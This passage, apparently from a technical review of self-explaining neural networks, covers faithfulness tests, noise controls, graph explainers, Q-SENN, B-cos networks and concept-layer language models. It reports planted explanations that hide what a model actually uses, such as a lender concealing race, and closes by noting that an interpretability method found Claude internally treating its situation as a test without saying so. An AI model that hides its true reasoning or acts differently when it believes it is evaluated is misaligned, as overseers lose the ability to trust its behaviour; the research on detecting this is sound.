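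Random weights should have a correlation of about zero with anything, so the 2026 faithfulness score can't be the plain correlation that Liu and colleagues defined. Some of the 2026 figures for faithfulness with retraining are also above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. Hammer and colleagues cite a different toolkit, Quantus, for their standard metrics, which may explain the discrepancy. SHAP's score of 0.09 is even stranger, because SHAP is designed to estimate Shapley values. Until someone reruns both designs with the same code, scores can be compared safely only within one paper.

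### Adding a column of noise

An analyst can also add a feature with a known effect to real data. Ronald Richman and Mario Wüthrich do this in *LocalGLMnet* because a deep network's variable selection is normally hidden. They add a column of random numbers unrelated to the outcome and train the model as usual. The correct coefficient for that column is zero in every row, so its actual coefficients show how much apparent effect the model produces when there is no real one. A real feature whose coefficients are no larger is a candidate for removal.

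Suppose a bank adds a column of random noise and its coefficients mostly lie between −0.1 and 0.1. An income coefficient of 0.8 is then well outside the range that noise produces, provided both columns have the same scale. If the coefficients for years in the current job also stay between −0.1 and 0.1, the loan officer should ignore that row of the table.

The control can also show whether an L1 penalty has pushed all the weight onto the feature farthest from its average. With 20 real features and one noise column, the noise is the farthest in about one row in 21. A network with this fault would give the noise a coefficient of zero for most applicants and a large one for about 5% of them. An analyst should therefore check the noise column's most extreme coefficients as well as their average.

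The control shows whether the model credits irrelevant features, not whether it divides credit correctly among relevant ones. A collapsed network that predicts entirely through its intercept passes the control because all its coefficients are zero, including the one for the noise. The false solution to y = x_1 + 3x_2 with coefficients 1 + x_2 and 3 − x_1 also passes, because it gives the noise a coefficient of zero even though it misstates the effects of x_1 and x_2.

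The noise can influence a prediction even without a coefficient, because the generator network also takes it as input. To check this, the analyst can replace the noise value with another random number and run the network again. If the score changes by more than a trivial amount, the other coefficients depend on the noise.

### Worse than a random explanation

Some of the most careful tests of built-in explanations come from work on graph networks, which classify structures such as molecules, with atoms as points and bonds as lines. A self-explainable graph network typically picks out a small part of the graph, called a subgraph, and is supposed to predict from that part alone. The subgraph serves as its explanation, as the coefficients do in a self-explaining neural network.

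Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested four such designs on two chemical and two artificial datasets. They checked whether each explanation was sufficient (the model gives the same answer from the explanation alone) and necessary (the answer changes when the explanation is removed). They then repeated the test with random subgraphs of the same size in place of the explanations.

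With this control, the explanation was more sufficient than a random subgraph in 11 of the 14 combinations of design and dataset with usable results, but more necessary in only seven. Many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. In one artificial dataset, a small motif fully determines the class. The PIGNN+P design classified every graph in it correctly, yet removing its explanation changed whether the answer was correct for only 1% of graphs, compared with 50% when a random subgraph was removed.

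The control also showed that ProtGNN's perfect score of 0.00 on a measure of unfaithfulness meant little for one of the chemical datasets, because random subgraphs scored 0.00 as well. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) includes this comparison in its measure, which equals 1 when an explanation is no more faithful than a random one.

Christiansen and colleagues suggest that some of the designs are faithful to their prototypes, but that this is no longer guaranteed when they translate a prototype into atoms and bonds. There is a similar risk in self-explaining networks when a grid of example images represents a learnt concept.

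### Different tests, different winners

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, showed that even the choice of alteration can change which model scores highest. They measured sufficiency for three designs in two ways. When they deleted links and also replaced the graph outside the explanation with parts of another graph, LECI scored 81 and GSAT 78. When they only deleted links, GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82. These differences are within the margins of error, but a supplier could still choose the test that favours its product. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the supplier also states how it altered the inputs.

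The same paper found that common tests of necessity don't penalize explanations for including unnecessary links. In the loan example, such an explanation would be a table with 90 rows, of which only three matter. As the explanations grew from the top 30% of links to the top 90%, the score on an existing measure rose slightly, from 18 to 21. The score on a corrected version, which deletes a fixed number of links, fell from 54 to 34.

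Azzolin and colleagues also proved that for ordinary graph networks that never give two different inputs the same output, a perfectly faithful explanation is uninformative because it has to include everything. Similarly, if a generator network reads the whole application and every part of it can change the coefficients, an explanation with full dependence must list the whole application. A short explanation can meet the strongest standard only if the generator network is restricted in what it reads or how it responds.

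### Explanations that only carry a code

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes the most serious failure. In its artificial example, each graph has red and blue points, and the class depends on which colour is more common. Every graph also has one green and one violet point, which are irrelevant to the class. A network can count the reds and blues, highlight the green point for one class and the violet point for the other, and then predict from the highlighted point. It classifies every graph correctly, but its explanation leaves out the red and blue points that determined the class. This is the same kind of label leakage as in the one-pixel digit classifier. The researchers proved that such solutions are optimal under the training objectives of five published designs.

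They first trained networks to do this on purpose. Three designs learnt to highlight chosen parts of the input that were irrelevant, such as image background or punctuation, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. A lender could use the same trick to hide a model's use of race. Because all the planted explanations were false, a good test should reject every one. The table shows the percentage rejected for one design, SMGNN.

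| | Show only the explanation | Delete links at random | Swap the rest of the graph | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured points | 12 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Digits | 88 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Molecules | 59 | 72 | 99 | 96 |
| Sentences | 8 | 4 | 14 | 54 |

Simple removal can pass an unfaithful explanation. Suppose a graph in the coloured-points example has five red points, three blue ones and one green one, and the network highlights the green point to signal that blue isn't in the majority. If we delete everything else, no red or blue points remain, so blue still isn't in the majority. The prediction stays the same and the explanation passes the test.

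The new test, the Extension Sufficiency Test, keeps the explanation and tries many combinations of the other points and links. If any combination changes the prediction, the test rejects the explanation. Removing three of the five red points is enough here, because blue then has a majority. The researchers tried 50 combinations per graph, and trying more raised the rejection rate for the hardest cases to about 65%. A rejection isn't conclusive, since an unusual combination may change the prediction even when the explanation is sound. The researchers accept these false alarms to miss fewer bad explanations.

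The failure also occurred without manipulation. When trained normally to give short explanations, SMGNN classified 86.8% of digits correctly while highlighting the image background, and the test rejected 99.5% of its explanations. GSAT, a different design, classified 94.7% of the same data correctly and highlighted the digits, and the test rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. On sentences, the test rejected none of GSAT's explanations, but only because GSAT presented the whole sentence as the explanation. Reports of a sufficiency score should therefore always include the size of the explanation.

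An analyst at a bank can easily apply the same test by keeping every value in the applicant's table fixed, varying the inputs that don't appear there, and checking whether the decision changes. In the earlier example, the analyst would find that moving the applicant to another district reverses the approval, which no test of local effects could reveal.

### Training for sufficient subsets

Another approach makes sufficiency part of training. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) train networks to output a small set of input features along with each prediction. The set is meant to be sufficient, so that the prediction stays the same when the other features change.

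Suppose the coefficients in the loan table, 0.8 and −0.9 with an offset of −1.0, applied to everyone, and no debt exceeded $40,000. An applicant who earns $8,000 a month would score at least 6.4 − 3.6 − 1.0 = 1.8, so income alone is sufficient for approval. For an applicant who earns $4,000, the score could range from −1.4 to 2.2 depending on the debt, so the explanation has to include both features.

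Such an explanation makes a strong claim about the decision, but unlike a table of contributions, it doesn't show whether a feature helped or hurt, or by how much. The strength of the claim also depends on how the other features are allowed to change. If they are merely set to zero, the pattern of zeros can encode the answer. If they can take any realistic values, the prediction has to depend on the features shown, because a complete application doesn't reveal which features the explanation selected. A large input has too many possible values to try them all, so in practice a test uses a sample, which supports the claim but doesn't prove it.

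### A test protocol

The tests that take the least effort come first, and each later test is worth running only if the model has passed the earlier ones. A team should set its tolerances before it sees any results. It should also run every test that produces a score on random coefficients with the same overall size as the model's.

1. **Recalculate the score from the explanation.** Stop if the contributions and offset don't add up to the score, apart from rounding. This points to a fault in the software.
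2. **Shuffle the attributes between cases while keeping each generated formula.** Stop if accuracy barely falls and is still well above that of a constant guess.
3. **Add a noise column and retrain.** Stop if the noise gets coefficients as large as those of features that the explanations present as important, even in a small share of rows.
4. **Train the same design on artificial data with known effects.** The data should imitate the real table, as in Liu and colleagues' simulation of a wine-quality dataset, which copied the correlations between its 11 features. Stop if the coefficients often have the wrong sign, or if they do no better than random ones.
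5. **Change one feature at a time by a realistic amount and run the whole network again.** Compare the change in the score with the coefficient times the change in the feature. Stop if the two often have opposite signs, or if the error is large enough to alter decisions. An applicant who followed such an explanation could make things worse.
6. **Hold everything in the explanation fixed and vary everything else that the generator network reads.** Search for changes that reverse the decision, and try combinations as well as single inputs. Stop if a realistic change reverses it and the explanation doesn't name the input responsible. If that input is race or a close substitute for it, adding a line to the explanation isn't enough, and the model itself has to change.

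## Applying the design to images, medical signals and text

A bank can explain a loan decision with the contributions of a few features, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a formula over the raw input needs that many coefficients for each class. A long document has fewer words, but still far more than anyone will check one by one. Using learnt concepts in place of raw inputs shortens the list, but these concepts have no names.

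Image models usually compute contributions for a small set of feature maps rather than for individual pixels, as Ji and colleagues describe. A feature map is a grid that records where in the picture a pattern appears. The models then often estimate which pixels were responsible and highlight them. The feature maps' contributions may add up exactly to the score, but the highlighted pixels are only an approximation.

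### Q-SENN: five features per class

*Q-SENN*, the quantized self-explaining network, keeps the sum over learnt concepts but uses the same coefficients for every image. Each coefficient is α, −α or 0, where α is one number for the whole model, so a feature counts for a class, counts against it or has no effect. The model has 50 features, and each class uses about five of them.

The training procedure has four steps:

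1. Train an ordinary image classifier, with a penalty that discourages the features used for one class from responding to the same part of the picture.
2. Select 50 of its features (a standard ResNet-50 has 2,048) and fit a sparse linear formula for each class.
3. Keep only the largest coefficients, five per class on average. Replace each of them with α or −α, where α is their average size, and set the rest to zero.
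4. Retrain the features with these coefficients fixed, then fit the formula again and repeat.

For example, suppose the coefficients are 0.9, −0.7, 0.8, 0.1 and −0.05, and we keep three. The average size of those three is 0.8, so the list becomes 0.8, −0.8, 0.8, 0 and 0.

With 200 bird species and five features per species, each of the 50 features is used for 20 species on average. A feature that recognized only one species would be of little use for the other 19. Equal coefficients also discourage such narrow features, because a stronger response raises the score of every species that uses the feature by the same amount.

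The table gives accuracy in percent with ResNet-50. For the second column, the training photographs show each species against a typical background, but the test photographs do not.

| | Birds | Birds, changed backgrounds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.7 | 39.4 | 93.5 | 76.1 |
| Ordinary features, at most five per class | 77.7 | 36.0 | 89.1 | 58.0 |
| Q-SENN | 85.9 | 67.3 | 92.9 | 74.3 |

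Q-SENN loses less than two points of accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and is much harder than the datasets in the 2018 paper. The middle row shows that retraining the features matters, because cutting an ordinary network down to five features per class without it lowers ImageNet accuracy by 18 points. Q-SENN does far better than the ordinary network on the birds with changed backgrounds, probably because such a small model can't store all the accidental links between species and scenery.

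The evidence on the features is more mixed. The bird photographs come with human labels for attributes such as wing colour, so the researchers could measure how strongly each feature responds to its best-matching attribute. Q-SENN scored 2.2 and the ordinary network 1.0. A version without the rounding to α, −α and 0 scored 3.1, so rounding made the features match the labelled attributes less closely. But it also made them more like yes-or-no properties. The values of about 80% of the features fell into two clear groups, compared with 53% without rounding.

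The researchers also tried to name the features automatically with CLIP, a network that scores how well a caption fits an image. For each feature, CLIP selected one of about 312 attributes. When the researchers ordered all the attributes by the human labels, CLIP's selection ranked 43rd on average, compared with about 156th for a random choice. CLIP did better at selecting within one type of attribute, such as wing colour. The names are useful hints, but they are often wrong if taken literally.

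### What constant coefficients give up

Constant coefficients let an analyst write down how the model recognizes a species before seeing any photograph, and compare two species by listing the features that differ. Each coefficient is also the exact slope of the score with respect to its feature. Because the coefficients are the same for all images, they also can't encode the answer for a particular image.

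A formula with constant coefficients, however, can't make debt count more heavily in one district than in another, so the network has to build that interaction into a feature. For the function y = 1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2, it could compute the product x_1x_2 and pass it on as a third feature. The prediction would be perfect, but if the features are learnt, the reader sees only an unnamed number, and the opaque part of the model has moved from the generator network to the concept encoder.

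Stable coefficients don't protect the encoder from attack. The attack on PrototypeDL changed a digit's features while the coefficients stayed fixed, and Q-SENN's arithmetic doesn't rule out the same attack.

Classes that share features don't necessarily have anything visible in common. There are more than two million ways to choose five features out of 50, so a network could in principle recognize each species from an arbitrary code. Later work by the same group suggests that this worry is partly justified. Their successor design, *QPM* (2025), drops the negative coefficients and assigns features to classes by solving an optimization problem. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) report that QPM's features still mix unrelated concepts on every real dataset they examined.

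The researchers trained one model on birds and cars together to make the problem easy to see. Some features responded to both certain birds and certain cars. To split such a feature, the researchers recorded which of the network's internal units were active whenever the feature responded, and grouped the images by these patterns. The method chooses the number of groups automatically and assigns each class to one group instead of to the whole feature. In every feature that mixed the two datasets, it separated birds from cars perfectly, without labels identifying which images showed birds and which showed cars.

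Norrenbrock and colleagues also had the model output a set of possible classes that is guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate. Splitting the features made these sets smaller and so more useful. On ImageNet, at a rate of 88%, they were 66% as large as before. After the split, a feature that responds to a car's headlight no longer adds to the score of a gull. This also means that a single name for one of the original features would have described only part of what it did.

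### B-cos networks: one linear map for the whole network

B-cos networks, by contrast, explain their predictions directly in terms of pixels, with no separate list of concepts and no generator network. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that, for each input, a ReLU network without biases equals a single linear formula. For images, though, the coefficients of that formula usually look like noise. In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) changed the units so that training makes the coefficients readable.

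An ordinary unit multiplies its weights w by its input x. The result equals ‖w‖ · ‖x‖ · cos(x, w), where the cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A B-cos unit fixes the length of w at 1 and raises the cosine to a power B:

output = ‖x‖ · |cos(x, w)|^B · sign(cos(x, w))

With B = 2 and an input of length 1, a cosine of 0.9 gives an output of 0.81, while a cosine of 0.3 gives 0.09. The output can never be larger than ‖x‖, and it reaches that limit only when the weights point in the same direction as the input.

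This limit creates what Böhle and colleagues call alignment pressure. Training rewards a high score for the correct class. Since a unit can't raise its output by making its weight vector longer, it has to turn the vector towards patterns that occur in images of that class. A higher B reduces the output more when alignment is poor.

For any given input, a B-cos unit also acts as a linear one with the weights |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · w. Multiplying the weight matrices of all the layers together gives one matrix for the whole network:

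f(x) = W(x) · x

The network has no offsets between layers, so the pixels' contributions add up exactly to this output. Training adds one fixed offset at the end. Böhle and colleagues displayed the row of W(x) for the predicted class as a picture, and it resembled the object. Each pixel enters as six numbers (its red, green and blue values and one minus each of them) because a black pixel would otherwise be all zeros and could not contribute.

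| ImageNet accuracy (%) | VGG-11 | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 69.0 | 73.3 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| B-cos version | 69.6 | 71.7 | 73.3 | 75.4 |

The B-cos networks are at most two percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ones. Longer training raised the B-cos DenseNet's accuracy to 74.4%, but Böhle and colleagues downloaded the ordinary network already trained and did not give it the same extra training. The B-cos networks also took up to 60% longer to train and run.

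The researchers tested the explanations by putting nine images of different classes into a three-by-three grid, asking for the explanation of one class at a time, and measuring the share of positive contributions that fell on the right image. The B-cos contributions scored close to perfect, higher than every post-hoc method they tried, including LIME. The grids used only images that the network had classified correctly and most confidently, so the test shows the method at its best. It also checks only whether the explanation points to the right object, without testing whether it identifies what about the object mattered.

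### Exact sums that are not slopes

The entries of W(x) are not local effects, because W(x) changes with x. If a single unit has B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4), the input has length 5 and its cosine with the weights is 0.6, so the output is 5 × 0.6² = 1.8.

| | First input | Second input | Sum of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 3 | 4 | |
| B-cos coefficient | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| True slope | 0.984 | −0.288 | 1.8 |

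Both sets of coefficients give contributions that add up to 1.8. The B-cos explanation assigns the second input a contribution of zero, but raising that input from 4 to 5 lowers the output to 1.54, because the whole input vector then points further away from the weights. Similarly, a pixel in a photograph can have no contribution of its own and still reduce the contributions of the pixels around it.

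Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025), in *SIC*, prove that B-cos contributions satisfy six standard axioms for explanations, including that the contributions account for the whole score. None of these axioms requires a coefficient to be a slope. Wolf and colleagues object instead that the network computes a new matrix for each image and so does not describe a class as a whole. Their own design compares an image with a few typical training images of each class, and uses a B-cos network to show which parts of the new image and of the training images produced the similarity.

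### Electrocardiograms

In the studies of antibiotics and survival, every coefficient belonged to a named measurement such as temperature. A standard ten-second electrocardiogram contains only voltages, 60,000 of them if each of the 12 leads is measured 500 times per second. The mesomorphic network of Thambawita and colleagues generates a coefficient for each one.

The generator network first compresses the recording to a quarter of its length and then expands the result back to full length. Without the expansion stage, the network could barely separate normal from abnormal recordings, with an AUROC of about 0.52 for conduction disorders, where chance is 0.5. The best version with this stage reached 0.970, against 0.973 for an ordinary convolutional network. For heart attacks, at the full 500 measurements per second, the scores were 0.963 and 0.979, respectively.

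The data came from PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 recordings. Thambawita and colleagues made sure that no patient was in both the training and test sets, which is important in medical data. They compared one disease at a time with normal hearts and removed ambiguous cases. This made the task easier than diagnosis in a hospital, where a patient may have several conditions at once.

A recording's 60,000 contributions are too many to read one by one, so the researchers add them up over short windows. With half-second windows that don't overlap, a recording has 240 sums, which fit on one chart. The researchers expect random fluctuations to cancel within a window while sustained patterns remain. But real evidence can cancel too. If one wave adds 5 to the score and the next wave in the same window subtracts 5, the window has the same sum as one in which nothing happened.

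The choice of zero matters here, as it did for income. The researchers shift each lead so that its average is 0, and any stretch of the tracing at 0 contributes nothing, whatever its coefficient. If the key sign is a missing wave, the evidence may have to appear elsewhere in the explanation.

Thambawita and colleagues call the explanations faithful by design, which is true of the exact sum. But their training objective contains only the prediction error and an L1 penalty, and Hammer and colleagues got accurate predictions with meaningless coefficients from the same combination. The main check on the electrocardiogram explanations is a web tool in which users remove a lead or a segment and see the new probability. This check is informative only if the tool regenerates the coefficients after each removal. Retraining the network with local fidelity regularisation would be a sensible next step,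 since the regularisation works on any input that the network can interpolate.

### A formula for each document

The contextual explanation network for film reviews could generate a formula over topics for each text. B-cos language models use the words themselves.

In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) started with BERT and two similar pretrained language models, which classify text. They removed every offset, replaced the ordinary units with B-cos units at B = 1.5, and trained the result on the task. Arya and colleagues had converted pretrained image models in a similar way in 2024, which takes much less training than starting from scratch. For each text, the explanation lists how much each token (a word or part of a word) added to the score of the predicted class.

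Accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less on news topics and hate speech, but from 94.1% to 89.9% on IMDB film reviews. Twenty rounds of additional pretraining after the conversion raised the IMDB accuracy to 91.8%.

To test faithfulness, Wang and colleagues masked the words that an explanation ranked highest, ran the whole model again and recorded how far the probability of its original answer fell. A larger fall indicates a more faithful explanation. The table gives the average fall in percentage points, with the best post-hoc method for each model.

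| | News topics | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc, ordinary BERT | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| Post-hoc, B-cos BERT | 58.0 | 70.1 | 44.9 |
| Built-in, B-cos BERT | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |

The built-in explanations did best on all three datasets. On average, they beat post-hoc explanations of the ordinary model by 14.6 points, but beat post-hoc explanations of the same B-cos model by only 8.7. Roughly 40% of the 14.6-point lead therefore comes from the B-cos model itself, whose decisions depend more heavily on a few words that any good method can find.

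This study also had five annotators rate explanations of 50 texts on how well they understood and how far they agreed with them. The B-cos explanations scored significantly higher than those from three post-hoc methods. Ratings are weaker evidence than testing whether people can predict the model's behaviour, because people can understand and agree with an explanation that is wrong.

Concentrating on a few words can make a model more biased. In the hate-speech data, about 49% of the test posts containing the word "black" were labelled toxic. The ordinary model flagged 53% of them, the B-cos model flagged 57%, and a version with B = 2.5 flagged 74%. The alignment pressure made this bias worse, though the explanations make it easier to notice.

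### Language models with a concept layer

A classifier needs one formula per document, but a model that generates text makes a new prediction for every token, and a list of influential words does little to explain why the model predicted a particular token. Several designs therefore add a layer of concepts just before the output. *From Found to Designed* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun to build language models around concepts in this way.

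*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a strict concept layer reduces accuracy because it discards whatever its concepts don't cover. Some designs add a second, unnamed channel and train it to carry no information about the named concepts. Others represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score and allow only a linear formula after that.

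The largest model of this kind appears to be Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), released in February with eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the approach and reports that the main alternatives are all substantially smaller. Another readable design, in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026), has 1.3 billion parameters.

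Steerling's main network turns the text into a list of internal numbers, as any language model does. The concept layer then rebuilds that list as a sum of three parts, which Guide Labs' documentation describes as the most active known concepts, a remainder made of unknown concepts, and a small correction. According to Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, there are 33,732 known concepts, with labels such as "law" or "politeness", and 101,196 unknown ones. The last step is linear, so every concept has an exact contribution to the score of every possible next token.

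Suppose the text so far is "The doctor prescribed" and the model is scoring the word "antibiotics".

| | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 2.2 |
| Politeness | −0.1 |
| Unknown concepts | 2.9 |
| Correction | 0.1 |
| Score | 5.1 |

The entries in the table add up to the score, but in this invented example more than half of it comes from unnamed concepts. An analyst should therefore check how much of the score the named concepts supply in real text before relying on them. A concept also has the same effect on a given word in every text, and only the concept's strength varies. In that respect Steerling is closer to Q-SENN than to the original hybrid. The opaque part is again the network that computes the concepts.

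Soon after the release, a forum post titled *Steerling-8B* raised the concern that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable while the labelled concepts have no real effect on its decisions. Any concept with a sizeable contribution does affect the output, because the model computes its output from the sum. But the main network could learn to put other information into the score for "medicine", just as a concept score can carry the label in a bottleneck model. It could also send the same information through the unknown concepts. Guide Labs says users can suppress a concept without retraining. Suppressing "medicine" and checking whether medical content disappears from the text would test both possibilities.

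Guide Labs trained Steerling on 1.35 trillion tokens and, in its own evaluation, reports results within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. That is a good result for a readable model, but it doesn't show how much the concept layer reduces performance, because the other models differ from Steerling in more than that layer. Measuring this would require training two copies of the same network on the same text, one with the layer and one without. Guide Labs released Steerling as a base model, which continues a text but hasn't been trained to follow instructions.

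### How far this is from frontier models

The strongest commercial models are hard to compare with Steerling because developers rarely publish the models' sizes. Inkling, which the startup Thinking Machines released in July 2026 with its weights open to anyone, gives a rough lower bound on those sizes. The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines' first AI model 'Inkling'* reports Inkling's size and training data, and the company's statement that Inkling is not the strongest model available.

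| | Steerling-8B | Inkling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 975 billion | 122 |
| Parameters used at a time | 8 billion | 41 billion | 5 |
| Training tokens | 1.35 trillion | 45 trillion | 33 |

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. By that rule, Inkling used about 170 times as much compute as Steerling. This estimate is rough because Inkling's tokens include images, audio and video, and the two models generate text differently, but the difference is clearly more than a hundredfold.

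Developers of frontier models still explain them after training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic used before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. One language model translates Claude's internal activity into a sentence, and another is trained to reconstruct the activity from that sentence. The method revealed cases in which Claude internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. The generated sentences are much easier to read than a table of 134,928 concepts. But Claude doesn't use them to produce its answers, and the two models' training rewards accurate reconstruction, not faithfulness, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.
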